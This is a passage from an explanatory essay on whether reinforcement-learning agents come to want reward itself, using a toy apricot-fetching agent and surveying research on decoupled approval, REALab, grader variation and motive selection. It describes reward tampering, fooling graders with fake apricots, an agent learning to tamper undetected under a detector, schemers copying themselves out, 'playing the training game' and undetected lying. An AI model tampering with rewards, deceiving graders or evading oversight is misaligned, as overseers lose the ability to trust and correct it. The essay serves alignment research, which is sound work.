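The Arbital entry describes the toy problem as untested. Yudkowsky himself called this approach ad hoc, because the agent might learn only to avoid one kind of interference that it causes itself. If somebody else started tampering with the reward button, he would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of its reward. He still thought the experiment was worth trying.

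### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

In all these proposals, the update still strengthens or weakens what the agent actually did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, cut that connection. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. Since the score already looks ahead, the agent only has to pick the most approved action at each step. The policy draws two actions independently. The agent performs one, and the supervisor scores the other, which is called the query. The update then adjusts the agent's tendency to take the queried action:

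$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $k$ is the query, $s$ is the situation, and $\tilde d$ is the approval reading after any tampering.

Suppose the apricot agent can fetch the apricot, which has an approval of 1, or shove the register, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. If the supervisor scores the action performed, fetching gets 1 and shoving gets 10, so the agent learns to shove. With a separate query there are four cases:

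| | Query: fetching | Query: shoving |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches | 1 | 0 |
| Agent shoves the register | 11 | 10 |
| Average at even odds | 6 | 5 |

Fetching now leads by 1, exactly as it does in the supervisor's honest scores. The extra 10 turns up equally often for both queries, so it favours neither. In general, a bonus $c$ that depends on the action performed but not on the query contributes

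$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=0$$

to the average update. The two expectations separate because the policy draws the actions independently, and the second is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must always add up to 1.

This is an exception to the pattern so far. An agent that always shoved the register would find 10 in it every time, while one that always fetched would find 1. The shoving agent's reward-signal goal fits in the strict sense, since it gets the highest available number. But as long as an agent keeps some chance of fetching, the average update pushes it towards fetching. The argument that a reward-signal goal always fits is persuasive because training normally strengthens whatever brings in the highest number, but here training strengthens fetching, which brings in a lower one.

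The updates still don't remove a goal about the *source* of the number. An agent that wants to do whatever the supervisor would score highly gets the same approval as one that wants apricots when the supervisor is right, and more when the supervisor is wrong. If a plastic apricot fools the supervisor, a query about plastic apricots also earns 1. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and leave how to obtain it to other work.

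The proof also assumes that the bonus is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, where an agent may have "self-aggrandizing" actions that raise scores only for queries about those actions. Talking a supervisor into preferring plastic apricots would be one such action. If shoving adds 10 only when the query is about shoving, and the agent shoves half the time, then queries about fetching average 1 and queries about shoving average 5. If the agent shoves with probability $q$, queries about shoving average $10q$, so fetching averages more as long as $q$ is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can work under such conditions, but they haven't proved it.

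### Rewards made of blocks

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel the agent can't touch, so they can't be used to study tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator without such a channel. It represents feedback as the distance along one axis between two blocks in the same room as the agent. If the agent pushes one block, it corrupts the next reading, and if it pushes the other, it corrupts all later readings.

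Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and taking the large apple ended the episode. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it was not designed to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the number written to the blocks and the number read from them ever differed by more than 10.

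| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

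The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradient, the family of methods that includes the apricot agent's update rule, had the same rate.

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that judges each step separately has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, though it will pick one up and throw it if it comes across one while gathering apples. Decoupling then removed over half of the remaining tampering. Tampering rates for these agents varied by less than 3% between runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Rates for the ordinary agents varied by about 20%, so the difference between 78% and 84% could easily be chance.

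When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. The agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Penalizing detected tampering gives the agent a reason to tamper undetected, whereas decoupling removes the incentive to tamper whether or not anyone notices.

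These results show what the agents did with the blocks, but not whether an agent's goal was apples or approval. The supervising network judged well how to collect apples, so both goals led to the same actions.

Later work has mostly developed related ideas. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) places decoupled approval in a wider family of methods that remove an agent's incentive to influence some delicate part of the world, and warns that designers must also show that this part is stable. *MONA* (2025) keeps the step-by-step approval and considers how much it should depend on what the agent achieves. At one extreme, a supervisor can predict how useful an action will be without observing the results. At the other, the supervisor could let the whole episode play out and score the action by its final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A supervisor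 who relies on results may also approve a step in a trick without understanding it.

Redwood Research suggests that developers could use this kind of approval to shape a reward-directed goal they can't prevent. A model might then care about the return on a single action instead of the reward for a whole episode. That would still be a goal about reward, but taking over the world with one action would be nearly impossible.

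### Penalizing mistaken reward-seekers

A reward-seeker with false beliefs can lose reward, and trainers could try to exploit this. Suppose they hang a false notice in the apricot room that anything orange will earn a reward today, and leave an orange ball closer to the agent than the apricot. A reward-seeker that believes the notice puts the ball on the plate and gets 0, while an agent that wants an apricot on the plate gets 1. The reward-signal goal still fits, because fit assumes true beliefs, but training can punish this reward-seeker's mistake.

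As with the agent that wrongly thought the person had gone to lunch, however, training could weaken either the interest in reward or the false belief. Let $w$ be the chance that the model acts on its interest in reward, and $b$ the chance that it believes the notice, so that it fetches the ball with probability $wb$. If training adjusts both numbers in whatever direction reduces $wb$ fastest, then

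$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-w,$$

and $w^2-b^2$ stays constant. A model that starts with $w=0.9$ and $b=0.5$ stops believing the notice when $w$ has fallen to about 0.75. It then makes no more mistakes, so nothing pushes $w$ any lower. If it starts with $w=0.5$ and $b=0.9$, its interest in reward disappears first. The penalty therefore works best early on, against a weak interest in reward and a firm false belief.

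New kinds of notice could gradually weaken the stronger reward-seeker. If it believed each one with probability 0.5, the first three would lower $w$ to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.24, and the fourth would eliminate it. But the model may learn that notices in this room tend to be false. If it believes each new one half as readily as the last, $w$ never falls below about 0.69, however many notices the trainers post.

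A large network has far more than two adjustable numbers, and this calculation can't predict which of them will change. There are reasons to expect the beliefs to change first. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that fitness-seekers will adapt to new incentives after very little training, because they mostly need to learn what now earns reward and can work out the rest. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this preliminary support for their worry that training changes beliefs instead of preferences. Beliefs alone can make a large difference to behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what a grader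 rewards, and late in training this strongly affected whether the model behaved honestly.

The model also has to believe the notice. Højmark and colleagues reproduce selected transcripts in which models treat a stated grader preference as a trap and side with the developer or the user instead. If a model does this only because it expects the real grader to approve, it has kept its goal and avoided the penalty.

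Planting false notices can also make a model distrust what developers say about reward. Redwood Research would like developers to describe rewards honestly, at least in one trusted part of the prompt, so that a reward-seeking model will believe them. Developers could then redirect such a model by telling it what they reward, perhaps without further training. Each false notice that a model recognizes as false makes this harder. It also gives the model reason to doubt honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer it high reward for misbehaving.

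## Does varying the system that computes the reward help?

Trainers can also replace the equipment and people that produce the reward. The apricot agent could train on several machines, with several grading programs and many human raters. Each replacement rules out goals about the thing replaced, and a trick that works on only one grader may no longer be worth using. But replacing graders doesn't rule out a goal about whatever is grading the agent at the time.

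### From a memory address to a role

Storing the reward in a different place each time rules out the goal of a high number at one memory address. Varying the machine, program or person that computes the reward likewise rules out goals about any particular one.

| What the agent wants | Variation that rules it out | A goal that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| A high number at one memory address | Store the reward at another address | A high number anywhere on this machine |
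| A high number anywhere on this machine | Train on another machine | A high score from this grading program |
| A high score from this grading program | Use another program | The approval of Anna, who checks the plate |
| Anna's approval | Have other people check the plate | A high score from whatever computes my reward |
| A high score from whatever computes my reward | None | |

The trainers have to do this thoroughly, because if Anna stays at home whenever Ben judges, the goal "Anna or Ben approves" still fits. To rule it out, they can bring in a third judge, Carla, and have Anna and Ben approve of everything while Carla's verdict sets the reward. An agent that wants approval from Anna or Ben then has no reason to lift the apricot. This is the same method as putting photographs in front of both cameras. It works against any fixed list of graders as long as somebody outside the list judges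 correctly.

The phrase "whatever computes my reward" identifies a grader by its role, not by a list of particular graders. It therefore still refers to something when the grader is replaced, just as "the mayor" still refers to someone after voters replace the mayor.

Some language models already seem to think about grading in this general way. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, agrees that the grader in their reasoning can't be identified with any actual human. He adds that models reason about which graders are likely across a range of environments, and in some of them search for a literal grader. In a discussion of *Physics of RL*, its author lists three questions a reward-seeking model might ask: what the grader wants, what will update its weights, and what number a particular memory location holds. Moving the reward to another memory address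 makes only the last question useless.

The same score from the grader can also lead to different updates. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen whatever the better ones did. Redwood Research points out that this could favour an agent that sabotages the other attempts. If four attempts all score 0.9, none of them beats the average. If one attempt cuts the other three to 0.1, it still scores 0.9, but the average falls to 0.3, which puts it 0.6 ahead. The sabotage helps an agent that wants the update to favour it, but not one that only wants a high score. So an agent's goal could be about "whatever decides how I am updated" rather than "whatever computes my reward".

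Trainers can also vary the update. They can change the step size, switch to another learning rule, or drop rewards and train the agent to imitate written examples. Each change affects what an agent should do if its goal concerns whatever decides the update. If it is trained by imitation, for example, it should copy the examples. But no change can make this goal favour an action that the update doesn't strengthen, because whatever decides the update determines which actions are strengthened. Decoupled approval made the number in the register a poor guide to what training strengthened, but the supervisor's approval still decided the update, so a goal about that approval still fitted the training.

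Skipping the update doesn't help either, because an episode without one teaches the agent nothing.

### Three graders and three tricks

Variation can still change what an agent with the reward-signal goal does. Suppose three graders take turns at random, and the agent can't tell which one is grading. The graders are a person who looks at the plate, a program that examines a photograph, and a machine that detects the scent of apricots. A wax apricot fools only the person, a printed picture fools only the program, and a drop of scented oil fools only the machine. Each trick earns 1 from the grader it fools and 0 from the others. Doing the task honestly earns an average of 0.9 from each grader, because the agent drops one apricot in ten.

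The average rewards are

$$\text{any one trick: }\tfrac{1}{3}(1+0+0)\approx 0.33,\qquad \text{honest work: } 0.9.$$

An agent with the reward-signal goal therefore fetches real apricots, even if it doesn't care about fruit. With one known grader, it would have used a trick to get a reward of 1 instead of 0.9.

Training also makes tricks rarer in an agent that has no goal at all, because tricks score below the agent's average reward. If that average is about 0.9, a trick that works scores 0.1 above it and a trick that fails scores 0.9 below. Two tricks in three fail, so tricks score about 0.57 below average overall.

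This protection depends on the agent not knowing which grader is in use. A trick is worth trying once the agent is more than 90% sure. If the sniffing machine hums, and the hum identifies it correctly 95% of the time, using the oil whenever the agent hears the hum gets an average reward of 0.95. An agent that recognises the grader for certain in only one episode out of ten, and works honestly in the rest, averages 0.91. An agent with the outcome goal still averages 0.9, so that goal no longer gets the most reward. Finding out which grader is in use would also be worth up to 0.1 in reward per episode to the agent.

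Adding graders to the rotation makes a blind guess less likely to succeed, but it doesn't help much once the agent can tell which grader is in use. The trainers would do better to remove the clues that distinguish the graders, for instance by giving them all the same hum.

The protection also disappears if one trick fools all the graders. A trick that fools two of the three earns only 0.67, still less than honest work, but a trick that fools all three earns 1. In a rotation of twenty graders, a trick that fools nineteen earns 0.95. The protection therefore depends on the graders having different weaknesses. Three programs that learned from the same human ratings may have picked up the same errors, and three people may all be fooled by the same wax apricot. The agent might also combine tricks by scenting the wax apricot while holding up the picture.

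All the graders also send their verdicts to the same training program. An agent that can overwrite that program's register doesn't need to know which grader is in use, and its interference works equally well with any number of graders.

Even when no trick earns more than honest work, honest behaviour doesn't reveal the agent's goal. An agent that wants apricots and an agent that wants reward both do honest work and earn 0.9, the highest average available. They will behave differently if somebody later puts them to work under a single grader that they recognise. If that grader is the person, the agent that wants reward will choose the wax apricot.

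### Which motives does training select?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) offers a way to compare many possible goals at once. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would have acted differently without it. Training selects a pattern when it leads to actions that increase its influence. These patterns include both motives and simple habits, such as grabbing any rubbish in view.

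Their main example is an agent that writes code. Its reward on each episode is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a second network that judges the work. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its main path is roughly this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward used for the update → influence in deployment → long-term results

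The reward recorded in the log files doesn't affect the model's update, so a goal about the logged reward can stop fitting what training reinforces.

One can predict how a motive will fare by finding its target on the graph and asking what a capable agent would do to reach it, often without working out the actions in detail. If those actions would also increase the motive's influence in deployment, training favours the motive. On this simplified graph, three groups of motives can fare as well as possible.

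Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment or for something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers are fitness-seekers because, on this graph, the agent's actions affect influence only through reward.

Schemers have goals that influence would help them achieve. In Ngo's example, a model seeks high reward in training because it wants to make money later. A schemer may do less well than a fitness-seeker if it gives up influence for a better way to achieve its goal, such as copying itself out of the developers' computers.

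The remaining group is mixtures of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. The coding agent might want to pass correct tests, to pass mistaken tests and to please the reward model. None of these motives is enough by itself. An agent that cares only about correct tests, for example, loses reward whenever a test is wrong. But an agent that has all three with the right weights earns as much reward as a reward-seeker, without having any concept of reward.

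A narrow motive may also operate only in certain situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that cared about exploiting flaws in the reward when it wrote code but behaved as intended in chat. Such a motive needs to correlate with reward in only a small part of training, so a great many such motives are possible.

The motive the developers intended does as well as these only where the reward matches the developers' intentions. Mallen and Shlegeris treat this as a disadvantage but not as proof that training will eliminate the intended motive, because training ends before behaviour is perfect and favours some motives for reasons other than reward.

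### What variety does to narrow motives

Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers might use only a few reward functions, such as one fixed reward model and a set of tests. The agent could then earn full reward with a separate motive for each function. In the apricot room, an agent that recognises the three graders could learn to use wax for the person, a picture for the program and oil for the machine, and it would earn a reward of 1 every time without connecting the three.

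When the grader is new, the agent has no narrow motive that fits it, but the agent may understand grading well enough to work out what will earn reward. If it acts on that understanding and succeeds, the update strengthens the general motive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. A general grammatical pattern helps predict millions of sentences, so training strengthens it far more often than it strengthens the memory of any one sentence.

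An invented example shows how the speed at which graders change matters. Suppose each new grader is recognisable and has its own trick that earns a reward of 1. An agent with only narrow motives takes 30 episodes to find the trick by trial and error, while a reward-seeker works it out in 5. Until then, both do honest work, which earns 0.9. An agent with the outcome goal never uses the tricks. The table gives each agent's average reward.

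| Episodes before the grader changes | Narrow motives | Reward-seeker | Outcome goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The reward-seeker's lead over the narrow motives is only 0.025 when the grader changes every 100 episodes, and 0.075 when it changes every 20. The lead disappears only when the graders change so fast that even the reward-seeker can't keep up. So trainers who add some variety may remove the narrow motives and leave the reward-seeker ahead. For the outcome goal to do as well as the reward-seeker, trainers need either to change graders faster than the agent can work them out, which becomes harder as agents improve, or to use graders that the agent can't fool.

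*Physics of RL* puts the general hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, into a simple mathematical model. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't. Its average reward in one environment is then

$$p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L,$$

where $p$ is the probability that it reasons about reward, $s_R$ is its average reward when it does, and $s_L$ is its average reward when it relies on skills particular to that environment. When $s_R$ is larger than $s_L$, training raises $p$. But training also improves both kinds of skill.

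With few environments, the local skills may catch up before $p$ has grown much, and reward-seeking then stays rare. Many environments can change the result if reasoning about reward carries over from one to another and local skills don't. Every success then makes reward-seeking a little more likely everywhere, while the agent has to learn each local skill from scratch. The essay uses "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. In the essay's simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies it by roughly the same factor.

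These results depend on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically in the author's view, that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't improve the agent's performance when it reasons about reward. The author advises against taking the details too seriously and suggests testing the model on small training runs, where researchers can measure each quantity.

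OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks are rewarded or graded over the course of reinforcement learning across diverse environments. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the increase alone doesn't show that variety caused it.

Variety also helps goals that have nothing to do with reward. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well between environments too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The outcome goal is just as general, since "put an apricot on the plate" works under any accurate grader. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin around would penalise running right and help both the goal of getting the coin and that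 of getting reward. Variety therefore favours the reward-signal goal over narrow motives, but the reward-signal goal's advantage over the outcome goal comes from errors in the reward.

### Reward for an episode, an action or a place in deployment

The phrase "whatever computes my reward" also doesn't specify which reward the agent wants. Mallen distinguished several possibilities in a January 2026 essay for Redwood Research.

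A model might want reward only on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, which need not be a whole conversation. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode. Such a model would then have no reason to hide its earlier mistakes, provided that reporting them earns reward.

A model might instead want a high *return* on its current action. The return is the reward from that moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

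$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. If they don't discount it, the return on every action equals that reward, so the two goals recommend the same behaviour and changing the grader doesn't separate them.

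Separate feedback on each action can distinguish an agent that wants the highest total reward from one that cares only about the current action's return. Suppose the apricot agent first chooses a route and then carries the fruit, and the update for each action uses only that action's score. A supervisor gives the short route 1 and the safe route 0.8. Carrying the apricot earns an average of 0.5 on the short route, where the agent often drops it, and 1 on the safe route. The agent that wants the highest total chooses the safe route, for 1.8 instead of 1.5, while the agent that cares only about the current action's return chooses the short route, which the update favours.

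A deployment influence-seeker wants to shape what the model does once people use it. High reward usually helps with this, but not always. Many training methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, so extremely high returns have no extra effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that any return above 2 counts as 2. A gamble with a 10% chance of returning 20, and nothing otherwise, has an average return of 2, while a safe option always returns 1. With the cap, the gamble contributes only 0.2 to the average update and the safe option contributes 1. Training therefore favours the safe option, so an agent that wants influence would choose it, while an agent that wants the highest average return would choose the gamble.

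Developers also choose which models to release, using tests whose results may never reach the register. A model that accepts reward for harmful behaviour may fail such a test, and the developers may then retrain or discard it, so an influence-seeker would turn down the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that strict reward-seeking is no longer among the fittest motives once these choices are taken into account. The reward-signal goal still fits every training environment, but it can lose at this later stage of selection. An influence-seeker has an advantage there because its goal also covers "whatever decides whether I am used", which is another description by role.

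Some models might care about what happens beyond the current episode without caring about deployment for its own sake. Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), suggests that early in reinforcement learning a model may pursue reward for every copy that shares its weights. Its pretraining text often refers to an AI by a single model name, as though all the copies were one individual. This goal may survive if training puts little pressure on it.

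Developers who can't prevent a model from pursuing reward might still influence whose reward it pursues. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research mentions a proposal to train copies of a model in situations that look identical, using reward functions designed by different people. The developers would deploy only the copy trained on their own reward function, and would need to convince the model of this. The aim is a model that responds to its developers' incentives and ignores offers from anyone else. However, the model would still have a reason to deliver wax apricots if its developers' graders couldn't tell them from real ones.

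## Does training produce every goal that fits?

An agent that wants apricots on plates until 2040 and pears on plates after that would earn full reward in every apricot room built so far, but nobody worries about this goal. Countless goals fit any finite amount of training, and what an agent learns depends partly on which of them the learning method tends to produce. So someone could accept that no training environment rules out the reward-signal goal and still expect the agent to want apricots.

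### What a reward strengthens

The best-known version of this objection comes from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce agents whose main aim is reward.

Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste sets off a reward signal in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", learning would strengthen that thought too, and enough repetition might produce someone who cares mainly about reward. But the reward doesn't create the thought. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which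 sounds less like something to want.

Suppose the apricot agent has learned to fetch fruit and then discovers that the button changes its network. Past updates strengthened its computations about fruit and plates, but not an interest in being updated. The agent can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of fetching apricots, so if it wants apricots, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks that most goals give an agent the same reason, and that this is why people don't usually seek to stimulate their own reward systems. A reader of his follow-up essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, disagreed, arguing that people avoid drugs mostly because drugs are a bad way to get reward, and that many people would try a method that worked reliably.

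Turner also rejects the inference that selecting agents for reward must produce agents that pursue it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for pursuing reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

The selection is equally strong only if achieving the goal always coincides with getting the reward. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made this point in an exchange with Richard Ngo. Human evaluations don't perfectly track whether a model did the task, so training will normally include many cases that separate the early links of the chain from the late ones. In those cases, a model that cares only about the task scores worse than one that cares about the evaluation. The 10 episodes with plastic apricots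 were such cases.

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. The apricot agent's update rule is one of these. Agents that plan by calculating expected reward are different, because their designers built in the pursuit of reward. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Both could be right about the algorithms they have in mind.

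### Is reward a hard thing to want?

Ngo is doubtful for a different reason. He considers reward an abstract concept, only loosely related to what a policy observes. In many set-ups the policy never receives the reward as an input, and when it does, the reward arrives after the choice that produced it. The apricot agent can see the fruit and the plate when it decides what to do, so updates can easily give it goals about those. Ngo compares this to people, who care a lot about pleasure and pain but hardly at all about how their reward centres connect to the rest of the brain.

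Ngo also doubts that the goal makes sense outside training. An agent that still wanted reward after its release might devote itself to persuading developers to add its latest episode to the training data, which would be odd and noticeable. He expects capable models to maximise reward as a means to other ends, but he doubts whether they will want it for its own sake, especially over the long term, before they have learned other goals.

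Christiano replied that models will understand reward while they are being trained, but our ancestors knew nothing about genes. He thought a better comparison was between having children and leaving a legacy after death. People want both, even though nobody observes their own legacy. Reward can also keep a clear meaning after release. If developers train on a random sample of the model's real work, an episode's reward can mean the reward it would earn if they picked it. Training would not encourage a model to misbehave in order to be picked, because the misbehaviour would earn a low reward.

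Christiano thought there was about an even chance that models would learn to pursue reward before they were good enough to take over alignment research from people. Ajeya Cotra, whose essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) was one of those Ngo criticized, also put the probability at about 50% that models would care about some version of reward. Her essay doesn't depend on this, because the model it describes might want reward or something else that reward helps it get. In either case, the model understands its training well enough to "play the training game" by appearing safe because that earns the most reward.

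The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that agents trained by reward usually come to pursue reward. People might still care about the world, given everything else evolution built into them. If the probability that they would is 80%, then observing that they do shifts the odds against reward-seeking by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. One of Christiano's critics put the probability nearer 20%, which allows a factor of up to 5. Philosophers also haven't settled what reward is in a human being. In a talk on the subject, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on it, that it be simple enough to match an innate signal and that it be something people try to achieve.

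### An agent that has to discover its goal

Michael Cohen would also like to drop the word "reward", but he draws the opposite conclusion. He told Hear This Idea that his agent in the unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. That observation functions as reward whatever it is called, and the agent can interfere with it. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent would get far more reward than any person could without trying to.

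Cohen thinks "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess" describe the same agent. He prefers the second description because it draws attention to the "enormous inductive bias" such an agent needs. He doubts that this bias will arise by accident in agents that do more varied work.

He gives little weight to the comparison with evolution, because evolution is slow and can test a policy only on real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imagined cases involving sperm banks and correct the policy in advance.

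Cohen's answer is persuasive for agents that keep learning what their goal is while they act, but weaker for an agent whose task never changes. Once training has given the apricot agent a goal, the agent can see an empty plate and fetch an apricot without treating anything it sees as evidence about what its goal is.

### Models that have read about reward

Turner's original essay left open what happens when developers start from a language model. He argued that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that the agent would have no concept of reward that early. He no longer endorses this argument in the follow-up, because language models are trained on text about reward before they receive any. The thought "this will score well" can therefore occur from the start, and updates can strengthen it.

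He still predicts that ordinary reward training won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer. Models often find unintended solutions, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them, but he distinguishes this from pursuing the signal. A reader suggested that some models really want to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. In the apricot room, an agent with a goal like "something that passes for an apricot is on the plate" would use wax fruit but might never touch the register. Redwood Research likewise considers some goals close to reward at least as plausible as reward itself.

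### The outcome goal needs a bias too

If the rewards leave the goal open, something else has to favour apricots. *The behavioral selection model* compares training to Bayesian updating, in which each motive starts with some probability and gains or loses according to how well its behaviour scores. Suppose that, before the trainers vary anything, the apricot agent has a 60% chance of learning the camera goal, a 30% chance of learning the outcome goal and a 10% chance of learning the reward-signal goal. The trainers then hang up the photograph, which rules out the camera goal. If the other two keep their proportions, the chances become

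$$\frac{30}{30+10}=75\%\ \text{(outcome)},\qquad \frac{10}{30+10}=25\%\ \text{(reward signal)}.$$

Varying the sensors was worth doing because it made the outcome goal two and a half times as likely. But it raised the probability of the reward-signal goal by the same factor, so the outcome goal is still three times as likely as the reward-signal goal, as it was before the photograph. With different starting probabilities, the reward-signal goal could have been the more likely one, and no photograph would have changed that.

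So the data show neither that the agent will learn to want reward nor that it will learn to want apricots. Anyone who relies on inductive bias to keep the agent from learning a goal about the register has to explain where a bias towards apricots would come from. At least seven considerations are relevant, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

A learning method may be biased towards simple goals, meaning those that take few of the network's parameters to represent. This bias favours one general motive, such as reward-seeking, over a large collection of narrow ones. Whether it also favours reward-seeking over an outcome goal depends on the training. In a room with nothing but fruit, "apricot on the plate" is simpler than any goal about registers. Across thousands of unrelated tasks, a list of outcomes grows long, while "whatever earns reward" and "do what the instructions ask" both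 stay short. Simplicity matters most when the rewards are nearly always right, because enough systematic errors would outweigh it, as in the banana peel example.

Any pressure to think quickly favours narrow habits most, then goals that lead directly to the rewarded action. It disadvantages schemers most, because they have to reason from a distant aim back to the present task. These differences are modest, since agents with any of these goals can rely on habits most of the time.

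Counting the goals that fit is only weak evidence about which kind training produces. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to seek reward as a means, whereas few goals are about reward itself. If each of a thousand such long-term goals were a ten-thousandth as likely as the reward-signal goal, together they would be a tenth as likely, and a million of them would be a hundred times as likely. The result depends entirely on the probability of each goal, which nobody knows. Counting also doesn't favor the outcome goal, which is only one goal among many.

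**Pretraining.** Language models learn from human writing, which is mostly about people who want ordinary things, and it still strongly influences their behaviour after reward training. This is probably the strongest reason, currently, to expect outcome goals. But the same texts also explain what reward is, and Turner worries that they teach models that clever AIs pursue it. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that imitation will influence models less as developers optimise behaviour harder.

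Developers write documents describing how a model should behave, which makes the intended goal salient. A model that has learned to imitate people who follow such descriptions may readily adopt that goal. This favours the outcome goal, though errors in the reward still work against it. Developers can reduce that conflict by changing the instructions to match what they reward, a method known as inoculation prompting. If they tell the apricot agent that anything resembling an apricot will do for now, it can put a wax one on the plate and still follow instructions.

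**The agent may never try some tricks.** Some learning methods provably find the best policy, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Suppose reaching the register takes ten particular movements in a row, and the agent makes each one by chance a tenth of the time. It would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts on average, so a million episodes of training would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Limited exploration therefore protects the outcome goal very well against difficult tampering, but hardly at all against an easy trick such as a wax apricot. It protects less well if the agent already thinks about reward, because such an agent can look for tricks deliberately.

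**The order in which the agent learns concepts.** Under the apricot agent's update rule, an average episode raises the preference for fetching by $\alpha\,\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of fetching. With the usual step size of 0.4, this is 0.1 at even odds but only about 0.004 once the agent fetches 99% of the time. If the agent learns about the register only then, it has little reward left to gain, so updates barely strengthen a new motive. An agent that already wants apricots may also avoid anything that would change what it wants. Both effects favour whichever goal forms first, which is probably the outcome goal for an agent that starts out knowing only its arm and some fruit. The order protects this goal much less in a language model, and systematic mistakes by the graders would leave more reward to gain, allowing updates to strengthen a new motive.

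A goal that develops first can still change later. If a model pursues reward only as a means to another goal, and never needs to do anything else during training, it might gradually lose the part of its network that represents that goal and come to pursue reward for its own sake. On the other hand, a few narrower motives might help the intended motive persist by earning the reward it misses.

### Behaving well and not getting caught

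Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the rewards will override most of these biases. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist. Under such a function, a penalty for lying has the same effect as a penalty for being caught lying, because an undetected lie brings no penalty.

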